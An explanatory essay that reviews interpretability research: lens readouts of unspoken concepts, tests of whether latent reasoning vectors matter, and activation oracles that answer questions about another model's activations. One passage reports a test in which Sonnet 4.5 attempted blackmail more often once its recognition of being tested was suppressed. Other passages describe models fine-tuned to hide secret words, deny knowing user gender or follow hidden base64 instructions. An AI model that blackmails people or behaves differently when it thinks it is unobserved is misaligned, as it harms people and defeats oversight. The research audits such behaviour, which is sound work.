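A lens returns only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears in Gurnee and colleagues' readouts as two separate words that the reader has to connect. When a model was considering blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragment `black`, and for "photosynthesis" it showed `phot`.

To reach longer words, the researchers built what they call a template lens. They had Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with a given word, and repeated this for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they averaged the activations at the ends of its passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed

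$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from other contexts.

On 126 prompts whose unspoken concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens found the concept less often the longer it was, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps showed the same pattern. When the question was about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, using the template lens to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens can read out the answer instead of the unspoken concept. A few words also ranked high in its readouts on many unrelated texts, so the researchers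 removed them from its vocabulary.

The 54% to 70% success rates come from 50 prompts whose intermediate concepts were all single tokens. Like LAMA's scores for stored facts, these rates measure performance on cases that the vocabulary makes easy to test.

A word's absence from the readout is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that their swaps mostly failed for number words, which appeared only weakly in the readout. They could not tell whether the model handles small numbers in another part of its activations or represents them in directions that don't match their tokens.

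### Chinese phrases that happen to be tokens

Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for some Chinese phrases, so a J-lens on Qwen can show concepts that would take several tokens in English. Researchers outside Anthropic fitted one to Qwen 3.6 27B and found that 什么意思 ("what does it mean") appeared on text whose meaning or genre was unclear. After a line about a drummer boy and a marching column, for example, it appeared just before "poem" and "song". It largely disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:". The researchers call such words meta-tokens because the words seem to describe what the model is doing rather than what the text is about.

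To test whether this direction matters, the researchers subtracted it and the directions for three similar phrases from the model's activations. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model recognised the pun on "beat", but the altered model wrote about nutrition. Similar changes occurred with rhymes and other wordplay, while subtracting random directions had little or no effect.

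However, removing the part of the activation along these directions generally had no effect either. The model's behavior changed only when the researchers pushed the activation further in the opposite direction. They think the J-lens direction imperfectly matches the true one, so removing it leaves some of the concept behind. The push might also have worked by moving the activation outside its normal range, in which case the result would be weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does. The phrases also appeared fairly often in ordinary chat, where they may or may not indicate real ambiguity.

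Another case involves a more specific prediction. When Qwen had to find the lowest common multiple of two numbers, "gcd" appeared in the readout. GCD stands for greatest common divisor, and one way to find the lowest common multiple is to multiply the numbers and divide by their GCD. For 27 and 90, the GCD is 9, so the answer is 2,430 / 9 = 270.

The J-lens direction for "gcd" had no causal effect, so the researchers used other prompts to estimate a direction for each GCD value, then replaced the direction for 9 with the one for 3. In examples they give, the model then answered 810, which is 2,430 / 3. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly that number. The researchers had learned which method to look for from the lens readout, but the evidence that the model used it came from directions found without the lens.

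The researchers searched many kinds of text and found few other convincing meta-tokens. They suspect that the vocabulary limits what they could find, and that models represent many similar concepts that have no token of their own.

### Frequent tokens

A replication on GPT-2 measured how much the lenses favour common tokens. It also tested how well each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction across 60 prompts. On this test, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two were one rank apart.

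The final step of both lenses adds a fixed amount to each token's score. In GPT-2, this amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it in the replication worsened the correct token's median rank at the first layer tested from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of the apparent accuracy at that layer had come from favouring common tokens, although the logit lens still did better than the J-lens at every layer.

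Another version of the replication kept only the largest 1% of entries in the average Jacobian. This J-lens beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers, but it gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. A rank-based score can therefore improve while the readout becomes less informative.

The 0 out of 11 result is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues report that in Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, because its purpose is to show what the model is disposed to say more generally. The replication also compared the lenses on the next five tokens, at one layer, and the J-lens was worse on all of them. This test is closer to the J-lens's purpose, but predicting upcoming text is still different from finding an unspoken concept such as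 "spider". The replication tried no swaps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication therefore gives good reason to doubt that the J-lens is the better readout for every model, but it doesn't contradict the experiments on multi-step questions.

### When the prompt already contains the word

Mentioning a concept in a prompt is often enough to put it in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence and checked whether a target, such as a kind of fruit or the result of a sum, reached the top of the J-lens during the copying. The target almost never appeared there when the prompt didn't mention the topic. It appeared in most trials when the prompt merely named it, and only slightly more often when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. It appeared about as often when the prompt told the model not to think about it as when the prompt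 merely named it. A word's appearance in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is reasoning about it if the user has already used that word.

Association can have a similar effect. After reading the single word "shark", Sonnet 4.5 had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its readout. "Spider" might appear after "spins webs" for the same reason, even if the model made no use of it. So the readout alone can't show that the model identified the animal in order to count its legs, but the change from "8" to "6" can.

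Some experiments kept the wording almost constant and changed only the evidence. In one, a user reported taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said that the pain had gone. At the same word later in the text, the readout contained "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. In another, a prompt described a series of choices between A and B, named two strategies (repeating the last choice and switching), and then stated that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. Words for repeating appeared after the happy outcome and words for switching after the sad one, although both prompts named both strategies. Swapping these words in the readout's directions reversed the model's choice.

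Gurnee and colleagues also changed the question before a passage without changing the passage itself. One passage stopped where an adjective should follow. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout of the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions. They conclude that the question determines whether the label enters the part of the activation that the J-lens can read.

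Question priming could explain some of this, since a question about parts of speech makes "adjective" and "noun" more likely whatever the passage says. The no-context baseline would be the same question without the passage. A passage that calls for a noun would also be a useful comparison, because "adjective" should appear less often there if the readout depends on the text.

In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many characters a line of text contained and counted the positions where number words or two-digit numbers ranked high. The numbers appeared when the question was about the count and were almost absent when the model only had to continue the text. Any question about a count could bring up numbers, so this difference alone is weak evidence that the model had measured the line. But when they replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for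 the corresponding numbers in the sixties, the model's answer in one example changed from 46 to 65. When asked for only the first letter of the count, the model changed its answer from "F" to "S". The question could make numbers likely in general, but it doesn't explain why these particular directions controlled the answer.

Words in the transcript can also reveal what a J-lens seems to discover. In a small test on Qwen2.5 7B, J-lens readouts helped detect when the model had silently followed a hint, with a score of 0.746 on new examples. A classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the experimenter had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the readouts provide any information beyond the text.

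### Words that are present but unused

A word in the readout may correctly describe the text but play no part in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in a particular language, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of the tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Someone reading only the ranked lists could not have known which tasks depended on the word.

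Interventions also have weaknesses, especially when the model writes a long answer afterwards. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model. But removing those directions may also have made it harder for the model to write words such as "fictional", and if it never writes that a situation is fictional, it can't use that statement later in its reasoning. The change from "8" to "6" doesn't have this problem, because the answer is the next token.

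## Hidden reasoning steps that the question already supplies

Claude answered "8" without first writing "spider", because the answer needed only one token. Latent reasoning models also keep all their intermediate steps internal. An ordinary reasoning model writes each step in words, which then become part of its input, but a latent reasoning model feeds a vector back into itself, so there is no text to check.

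The two best-studied designs are Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, and CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, each latent step computes

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $h_t$ is the final-layer activation at the last position, and $e_{t+1}$ is the vector the model receives next in place of a word's embedding. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the activation unchanged, while in CODI it is a small trained network. After a fixed number of steps, usually six, a special token ends the latent reasoning and the model writes its answer.

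Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps, and training gradually replaces those steps with vectors. CODI learns written and latent reasoning together, and training makes its activations just before the answer similar whether the reasoning is written or latent.

The logit lens can turn each latent vector into a list of tokens. On arithmetic problems, the lists often contain the intermediate results, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that many researchers have treated the vectors as a scratchpad that the model consults. Hao and colleagues argued that, on logic problems, the vectors hold several possible lines of reasoning at once. But the model can still attend to the question while it answers, so it may not need the vectors.

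### Answers without the latent steps

The simplest test is to remove the latent steps and ask the same question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026) did this with Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They cut the reasoning short by inserting the end-of-reasoning token after zero to five steps, then checked whether the answer matched the one the model gave after all six.

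Two of their datasets test logic with invented words. A ProsQA question might state that Tom is a bompus, that every bompus is a wumpus and that every wumpus is a zhorpus, among many irrelevant facts, and then ask which of two categories Tom belongs to. PrOntoQA asks similar questions with true-or-false answers. On both, the models almost always gave their final answer with no latent steps. On average, their answer stopped changing after at most 4% of the steps, compared with 47% to 98% for models that wrote out their reasoning.

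In another test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the latent steps but replaced each vector with its average over many questions, which removes any information specific to that question. Accuracy on the two logic datasets changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (April 2026), Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach also concluded that the model extracts the answer from its representations of the question and then copies it through the latent steps. Their Coconut model, based on GPT-2, scored 99.0% on ProsQA with six latent steps and 96.6% with none. They also used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of different categories. In Coconut, the answer dominated from the start, whereas in a model that wrote its steps, the correct next category dominated at first and the answer took over only at the end.

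Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version of Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. That comparison is unfair because only Coconut had learned from written solutions. When they trained each model to answer in all three ways (directly, with written steps and with latent steps), Coconut's direct and latent answers were equally accurate on both logic datasets. The accuracy of CODI's direct and latent answers differed by at most 0.4 points.

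Latent steps can matter on this kind of task if the network is small enough. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. Removing the latent steps lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, probably because a two-layer network can't follow the whole chain in one pass. A twelve-layer model scored 61.6% with the latent steps and 63.0% without them.

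Aswal and colleagues object that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the vectors had no effect, because the model may have another way to reach the answer when they are missing. They found directions in Coconut's vectors that changed its answers to logic questions more often than random directions did, but only when strongly amplified. Copying the vectors from one question into a run on another did nothing to bring back the first question's answer. So the vectors can influence the answer, but there is little sign that they normally do on this task.

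### Searching for the correct steps

On GSM8k-Aug, a set of school arithmetic word problems, replacing the vectors with averages did lower accuracy, by 5.8 to 31.5 points. Some of that loss may have occurred because the models were never trained without informative vectors. In the models trained to answer in all three ways, latent reasoning scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher than answering directly.

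Dilgren and Wiegreffe then asked whether the vectors contain the correct steps. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over the weekend. The solution, or trace, is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

Their search works backwards from the answer. It checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, then looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens of the latent vectors. For each number it finds, it looks for that number's operands in earlier vectors, so 10 and 3 must come before 30. If every number appears in a permitted order, the search counts the trace as found. In Coconut, it found every number. The first vector's top ten tokens included 10 and 3, the second vector's top token was 30, the fourth's top ten included 5 and 8, and the fifth's top token was 40.

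Another version of the search counts numbers from the question as operands even if they don't appear in a vector. This is reasonable because a model doesn't have to store a number it can still look up in the question. The search also succeeds much more easily, since it has to find only 30 and 40 instead of six numbers.

The choice matters most for CODI, whose vectors rarely show the question's numbers. The table gives the results that Dilgren and Wiegreffe reported for the two GPT-2 models in a workshop version of their paper. They accepted any of several known solutions to each problem, typically five. As a baseline, they searched for five traces from other problems, allowing the question's numbers, and counted a success if they found any of the five.

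| Model and prediction | Found without the question's numbers | Found with them | Any of five traces from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, correct | 65% | 93% | 7% |
| Coconut, incorrect | 24% | 36% | 8% |
| CODI, correct | 8% | 71% | 2% |
| CODI, incorrect | 4% | 24% | 2% |

With the question's numbers allowed, the workshop version reported success on 71–93% of correct predictions and 24–36% of incorrect ones. The latest version adds the two Llama models, which widens the range for correct predictions to 65–93% and leaves the range for incorrect ones unchanged. Without the question's numbers, the success rate on correct predictions drops to 8–17% for every model except the GPT-2 Coconut.

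### How many traces the numbers allow

The baseline in the last column is probably too low. A trace from another problem mostly uses numbers that are not in the question and usually ends in a different answer. A fairer baseline would combine the question's own numbers incorrectly.

Carmen's problem shows how much this matters. If we take two of the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 8 and allow only positive whole results, there are 19 possible first steps, with 14 different results. Nine of those results appear somewhere in Coconut's seven published lists (one for each of the six vectors it feeds back, and one more). Three complete calculations use each number once and reach 70:

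| Calculation | Numbers to find in the vectors | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 and 40 | yes |
| 5 × 3 = 15, 15 − 8 = 7, 7 × 10 = 70 | 15 and 7 | yes |
| 3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 10 = 14, 14 × 5 = 70 | 24 and 14 | no |

The middle calculation is nonsense because it subtracts a number of sudokus from a number of minutes, yet it passes the search when the question's numbers are allowed. It fails when they are not, because 15 appears only in the first list and no earlier list exists that could contain 5 and 3. The ranks also distinguish it from the correct calculation, since 30 and 40 each rank first in a list, while 15 ranks seventh in its list and 7 ranks no higher than fifth.

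For a rough chance rate, consider calculations that begin like the correct one, with two separate steps that together use all four numbers. There are 30 such pairs of steps. Leaving out the correct pair, both results appear in the lists for 8 of the other 29, or 28%. More generally, if each number has an independent chance $q$ of appearing, the chance of finding all $m$ numbers that a trace needs is

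$$P(\text{found}) = q^m.$$

Seven of the 12 possible results other than 30 and 40 appear, so $q \approx 0.58$. The probability is then about 34% for a trace that needs two numbers and 4% for one that needs six, before any restriction on their order.

These figures come from one problem with small, round numbers and leave out the last step, so they are not an estimate for the whole dataset. Some of the matches may not be accidental, because the model may compute 10 × 8 = 80 along the way. But a search that allows the question's numbers can clearly succeed by chance much more often than the baseline suggests, especially on short problems.

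### Correct and incorrect predictions

The gap in the search's success between correct and incorrect predictions looks like good evidence that the vectors contain real reasoning. If the question's numbers alone made traces easy to find, the search should do about equally well whether or not the model answered correctly.

However, the search favors correct predictions because it begins with the right answer, which is always at the top of the list when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, the right answer is among the top ten only 46.5% of the time for the GPT-2 Coconut and 49.9% for CODI. Otherwise, the search fails before it reaches a latent vector. Among the incorrect predictions where the search can start, it finds a trace about 77% of the time for Coconut (36 / 46.5) and 48% for CODI (24 / 49.9). Counting only these cases, the gap between correct and incorrect predictions shrinks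 from 57 points to about 16 for Coconut, and from 47 to about 23 for CODI.

Problem length may explain some of the remaining gap. On correct predictions, the search found traces for 99% of Coconut's two-step problems but only 38% of its five-step ones. The problems a model gets wrong are probably longer on average.

A trace found in an incorrect prediction may also have little to do with the correct solution. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, apparently by adding 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still found the correct trace, because 60 was sixth in the answer list. Since the search could use the numbers in the question, the only number it needed from the vectors was 40, which the wrong calculation also uses.

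So the gap between 93% and 36% is some evidence of real content, but much weaker evidence than it first appears. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the evidence from this search as correlational.

### Do the vectors do any work?

To test whether readable steps depend on feeding a model's activations back into it, Aswal and colleagues trained a control model that received fixed, learned vectors instead. On arithmetic, the control's activations matched a correct intermediate step more often overall than CODI's did. A readable step therefore doesn't show that the feedback produced it, since the model can compute the number from the question at that position.

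Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a search that doesn't start from a known solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the number 10 appears later. The highest-ranked whole number in one vector was 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. To decide between them, they changed a number in the question three times and checked whether the vector's number changed as each calculation predicted. It matched the prediction from 22 − 5 all three times and the prediction from the alternative only once.

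On 460 problems, this method found a complete trace for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut's correct predictions when each step had to pass one of the three checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The 67% figure is more trustworthy because the wrong calculation for Ali's medals passed once. These checks are better evidence than the backward search because they show that a vector follows a particular calculation. The model's answer may still not depend on the result.

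Experiments that replaced the vectors provide the strongest evidence that the model uses them. Researchers trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and gave it problems with a fixed structure. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 in the third vector and 16 in the fifth.

This kind of readout is easy to misinterpret. Someone who later applied a tuned lens to the same problem reported that several vectors contained 10, which they called the final answer. The correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of the question's three numbers, although the model may have answered 10.

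The researchers therefore replaced the third or fifth vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate result and fell if they had a different one. Replacing the fifth vector with an average also made the model give the answer implied by the new number much more often than replacing it with a random vector did. The model still usually did not switch to that answer, and the question still pointed to the original one.

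The researchers then removed that help by averaging the model's activations on the question over 50 versions with different numbers. This kept the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact question. Vectors from other problems worked just as well if their intermediate results matched, and did not help at all otherwise. The blurred question could not have supplied the missing numbers, so on these problems the vectors held intermediate results that the model could use. The gap between 20% and 55% suggests that the model normally gets a good deal of information from the question as well.

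These problems all had two intermediate results. The model had also learned from written solutions, which may have led it to store its steps in a form the logit lens can read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may work less well on models that learn latent reasoning with less written text to imitate.

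## Models that answer questions about another model's activations

When researchers apply the logit lens to latent steps, they get lists of single tokens, such as 30 and 40, which they have to piece together into a calculation. A verbalizer is a language model that receives activations from another model, called the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in sentences. Researchers usually build the verbalizer from a copy of the target, so both models store nearly the same facts about the world.

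A correct answer may reflect information the target model had stored or computed, which is what the researcher hopes to learn. But it may also come from the target's input text, information stored in the verbalizer, or the wording of the question.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. For example, a researcher runs the target on "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and saves the last token's activation at one layer. The researcher then runs the verbalizer on the prompt "The official currency of x," replacing the activation at "x" with the saved one, and the verbalizer continues the text as usual. Kaplan and colleagues used the same approach to have Llama 2 repeat words from saved activations.

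A model may be unable to interpret an activation from the middle of another network without being trained to do so. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA, also from 2024, therefore trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers. The verbalizer receives one layer's activations for every token of the target's text, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Most of the questions are about instructions the target was given, such as to talk like a pirate.

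Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks, hoping that they would learn to answer almost any question. A prompt for one of their oracles contains a layer number, a question mark for each activation, and the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" If $h_i$ is the oracle's own early-layer activation at one of the question marks and $v_i$ is the activation from the target, the program computes

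$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

This rescales the target's activation to the same length as the oracle's before adding it. If $h_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v_i = (0, 20)$, the program shrinks $v_i$ to $(0, 5)$ and the result is $(3, 9)$. Only the direction of $v_i$ matters, so $(0, 2)$ would give the same result.

The training set had about a million examples. In 64,000 of them, the oracle answered LatentQA's questions about instructions, and in 336,000 it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the other 600,000, it predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Predicting nearby words needs no human labels, but it teaches the oracle to recover text.

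### Answers from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether earlier tests of verbalizers required activations. They took six kinds of fact from those tests and compared Patchscopes and LatentQA tuning with a text-only baseline, in which the same model receives the original text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both target and verbalizer.

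| Fact to find | Examples | LatentQA tuning | Patchscopes | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 79% | 31% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 45% | 21% | 58% |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 66% | 41% | 59% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 67% | 32% | 67% |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 41% | 28% | 43% |
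| Average of the six | | 64% | 38% | 64% |

For Ministral 8B, the averages were 61% for LatentQA tuning, 27% for Patchscopes and 68% for the baseline. The Patchscopes scores are approximate. When the researchers ran the Llama cases one after another instead of in parallel, the Patchscopes average was 49%, and they attribute the difference from the parallel run to non-determinism.

The tie on Llama also depends on how one averages the scores. If each example counts equally, rather than each kind of fact, LatentQA tuning scores about 71% and the baseline 66%, because the tuned verbalizer did better on the two large sets of questions about athletes. On Ministral, the baseline stays ahead, 69% to 66%. Some of the tuned verbalizer's advantage on Llama may come from its shorter answers, which LatentQA trains it to give, since the baseline sometimes used up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer.

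The baseline removes the activations but keeps the question, the text and the model's knowledge, and its results show that these are usually enough to answer. Unlike the BERT test that hid the subject, it doesn't test the question alone. It also doesn't show that the tuned verbalizer ignored the activations. The verbalizer never received the text, and "The official currency of x" names no country, so it could only have learned about New Zealand from the activations. The tie means the activations helped it no more than the text would have.

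Li and colleagues tested how the question's wording affects the answer, though they describe no run with the question alone. When they inserted a wrong answer into the question, accuracy fell, especially for the tuned verbalizer. When a question about the New Zealand coin firmly stated a wrong currency, the verbalizer replied that the official currency "is indeed the Shekel", but it corrected the mistake when a question suggested the forint more tentatively.

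### Recovering the text

The verbalizer might work by reconstructing the text and then answering from it, a process researchers now call text inversion. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reproduce passages from their activations. Given the activations from every token, it reproduced text from the six tests almost perfectly, scoring 95 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap. An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and averaged 64% over the six kinds of fact, the same as the tuned verbalizer.

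With only one activation, as in Patchscopes, the best reconstruction scored 13. It often kept a sentence's structure but changed the key words, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answering from this text still averaged about 30%.

This shows that text inversion could explain the tuned verbalizer's scores on these six tests, but not that the verbalizer works that way. An activation that preserves the text could also contain information the target computed from it. The tests can't show whether the verbalizer reads that information or recovers the text and works out the answer itself, because either model can supply the fact that paella comes from Spain.

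### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues therefore taught the target facts that the verbalizer could not have learned in training. They invented 72 people, each with a country, a sport, a board game and a favourite food, drink and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They then gave the target a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the verbalizer for the person's country or another attribute.

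In the plausible version of the dataset, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses invented words throughout. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball. The table gives the scores for countries.

| Version | LatentQA tuning | Patchscopes | Text-only baseline |
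|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers scored the tuned verbalizer's answers on the shuffled version against the original, plausible countries, it was right 94% of the time. It was giving the country that the name suggested, much as BERT had done with French actors, even though the target had learned a different one. This suggests that the verbalizer wasn't reading the target's knowledge on the plausible version either, although it scored twice as high there as the text-only baseline.

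Patchscopes appeared to do better on two of the shuffled attributes, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games. But Li and colleagues had inserted each activation into all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn, and counted a success if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{32},$$

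which is already 20% for $p = 0.7\%$. To check this, they asked an ordinary Llama 3 the same questions 32 times each without activations, and it scored 19% on both attributes. The model still received the name, but shuffling had made the name useless, so this comes close to a question-only test. Most of the apparent success was probably repeated guessing among a small number of sports and games.

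The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. When the researchers prompted the target directly, it answered 50% to 92% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute, so it had learned most of the facts. The researchers conclude that verbalizers may be limited to their own knowledge of the world. But a model processing only "My name is Gravos Brixuna" need not retrieve his country, so the activations may not have contained the answer. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, simple probes recovered only 18% to 38% of the answers.

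In another experiment, the verbalizer had learned the fantasy facts and the target had not. A verbalizer that reported only information stored in the target would have scored zero, but the tuned verbalizer scored 12% to 45%. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses rather than facts it had learned, but neither kind of answer gives information about the target.

### Secrets missing from the text

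Karvonen and colleagues responded to this criticism by testing their oracles on secrets that were not in the text. They trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then applied it to fine-tuned copies of that model, so the oracle could not learn the secrets during training.

The clearest test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B as targets, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. Each target received the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The oracle received the target's activations from before its reply, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

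Neither the text nor the question can explain this, because both were the same for all 20 models. An oracle that ignored the activations would give the word $w_i$ with the same probability $q(w_i)$ whichever model it was examining. Its expected accuracy over the 20 models would then be

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} q(w_i) \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%,$$

since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The question might make "gold" a likely answer, but it can't make "gold" more likely for the model trained on "gold". Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report an even higher score of 46.6% on this task, using the activation from a single token. When at least eight out of ten sampled answers agreed, the answer was right 94.3% of the time, though this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

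Each model in another set had learned to treat every user as a man or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The same reasoning applies, but an oracle that ignored the activations could score 50% if both genders were equally common. With the best training settings, an oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions reached 91%.

The argument is weaker for another of their tests, in which Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions written in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Anyone who decodes the base64 can read the instruction, although Karvonen and colleagues say the prompt alone does not reveal the secret. An oracle could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it, so a text-only baseline would be useful.

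They also used subtraction to reduce the influence of the text. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice about a particular subject, such as risky investments, and gave each one and its original a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations, along with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" In one example it identified financial advice, which neither the joke nor the question mentions. An auditing program that used the oracle's descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, meaning that it roughly identified the subject of the fine-tuning. An existing method did equally well.

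The evidence from invented people is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled dataset with 100 people, and their oracles for open models gave the correct attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. Shuffling rules out guesses based on the names, but the untrained copy doesn't control well for guesses based on the question. Training may have made the oracles more likely to give a short answer such as "football", which will sometimes be right. Running the same oracle on blank activations would be a better control, but Karvonen and colleagues don't describe doing this.

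The secret words show convincingly that oracles can extract information that is in neither the text nor the question, so the reply to Li and colleagues succeeds on its main point. But this doesn't mean that a particular answer came from the activations. An oracle that is right 21% of the time is usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

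### Trying the oracles on other tasks

In March 2026, another group of researchers reported mostly disappointing results from using the published oracles to study Qwen3 as it reasoned. A language model acting as judge classified 49.4% of 77 answers about mathematics, physics and logic problems as vague or generic. Other answers were specific but false. When Qwen was calculating the number of ways to arrange plates around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in BANANA. When the researchers asked the oracle to predict the result of a calculation, it kept suggesting 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Numbers that stay the same for every problem probably come from the question put to the oracle or from the oracle's default answers, although the correct number may have ranked lower among its candidate answers.

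The most informative test held the nearby text constant. The researchers gave Qwen either a complete problem, such as one with a swimming pool's length and width, or a version with some of this information missing. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in Qwen's reasoning on both versions, and gave the oracle the activations from those phrases. The oracle's classification was the same for the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

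They also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. About 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 cases, remained after excluding answers that a language model could also give from the preceding text. In a smaller experiment, they edited Qwen's earlier reasoning to change its reason for stopping, without changing the words at the point of measurement. In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the phrase "units digit" came just before the measured words. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly in this experiment, it repeated a keyword from the nearby text.

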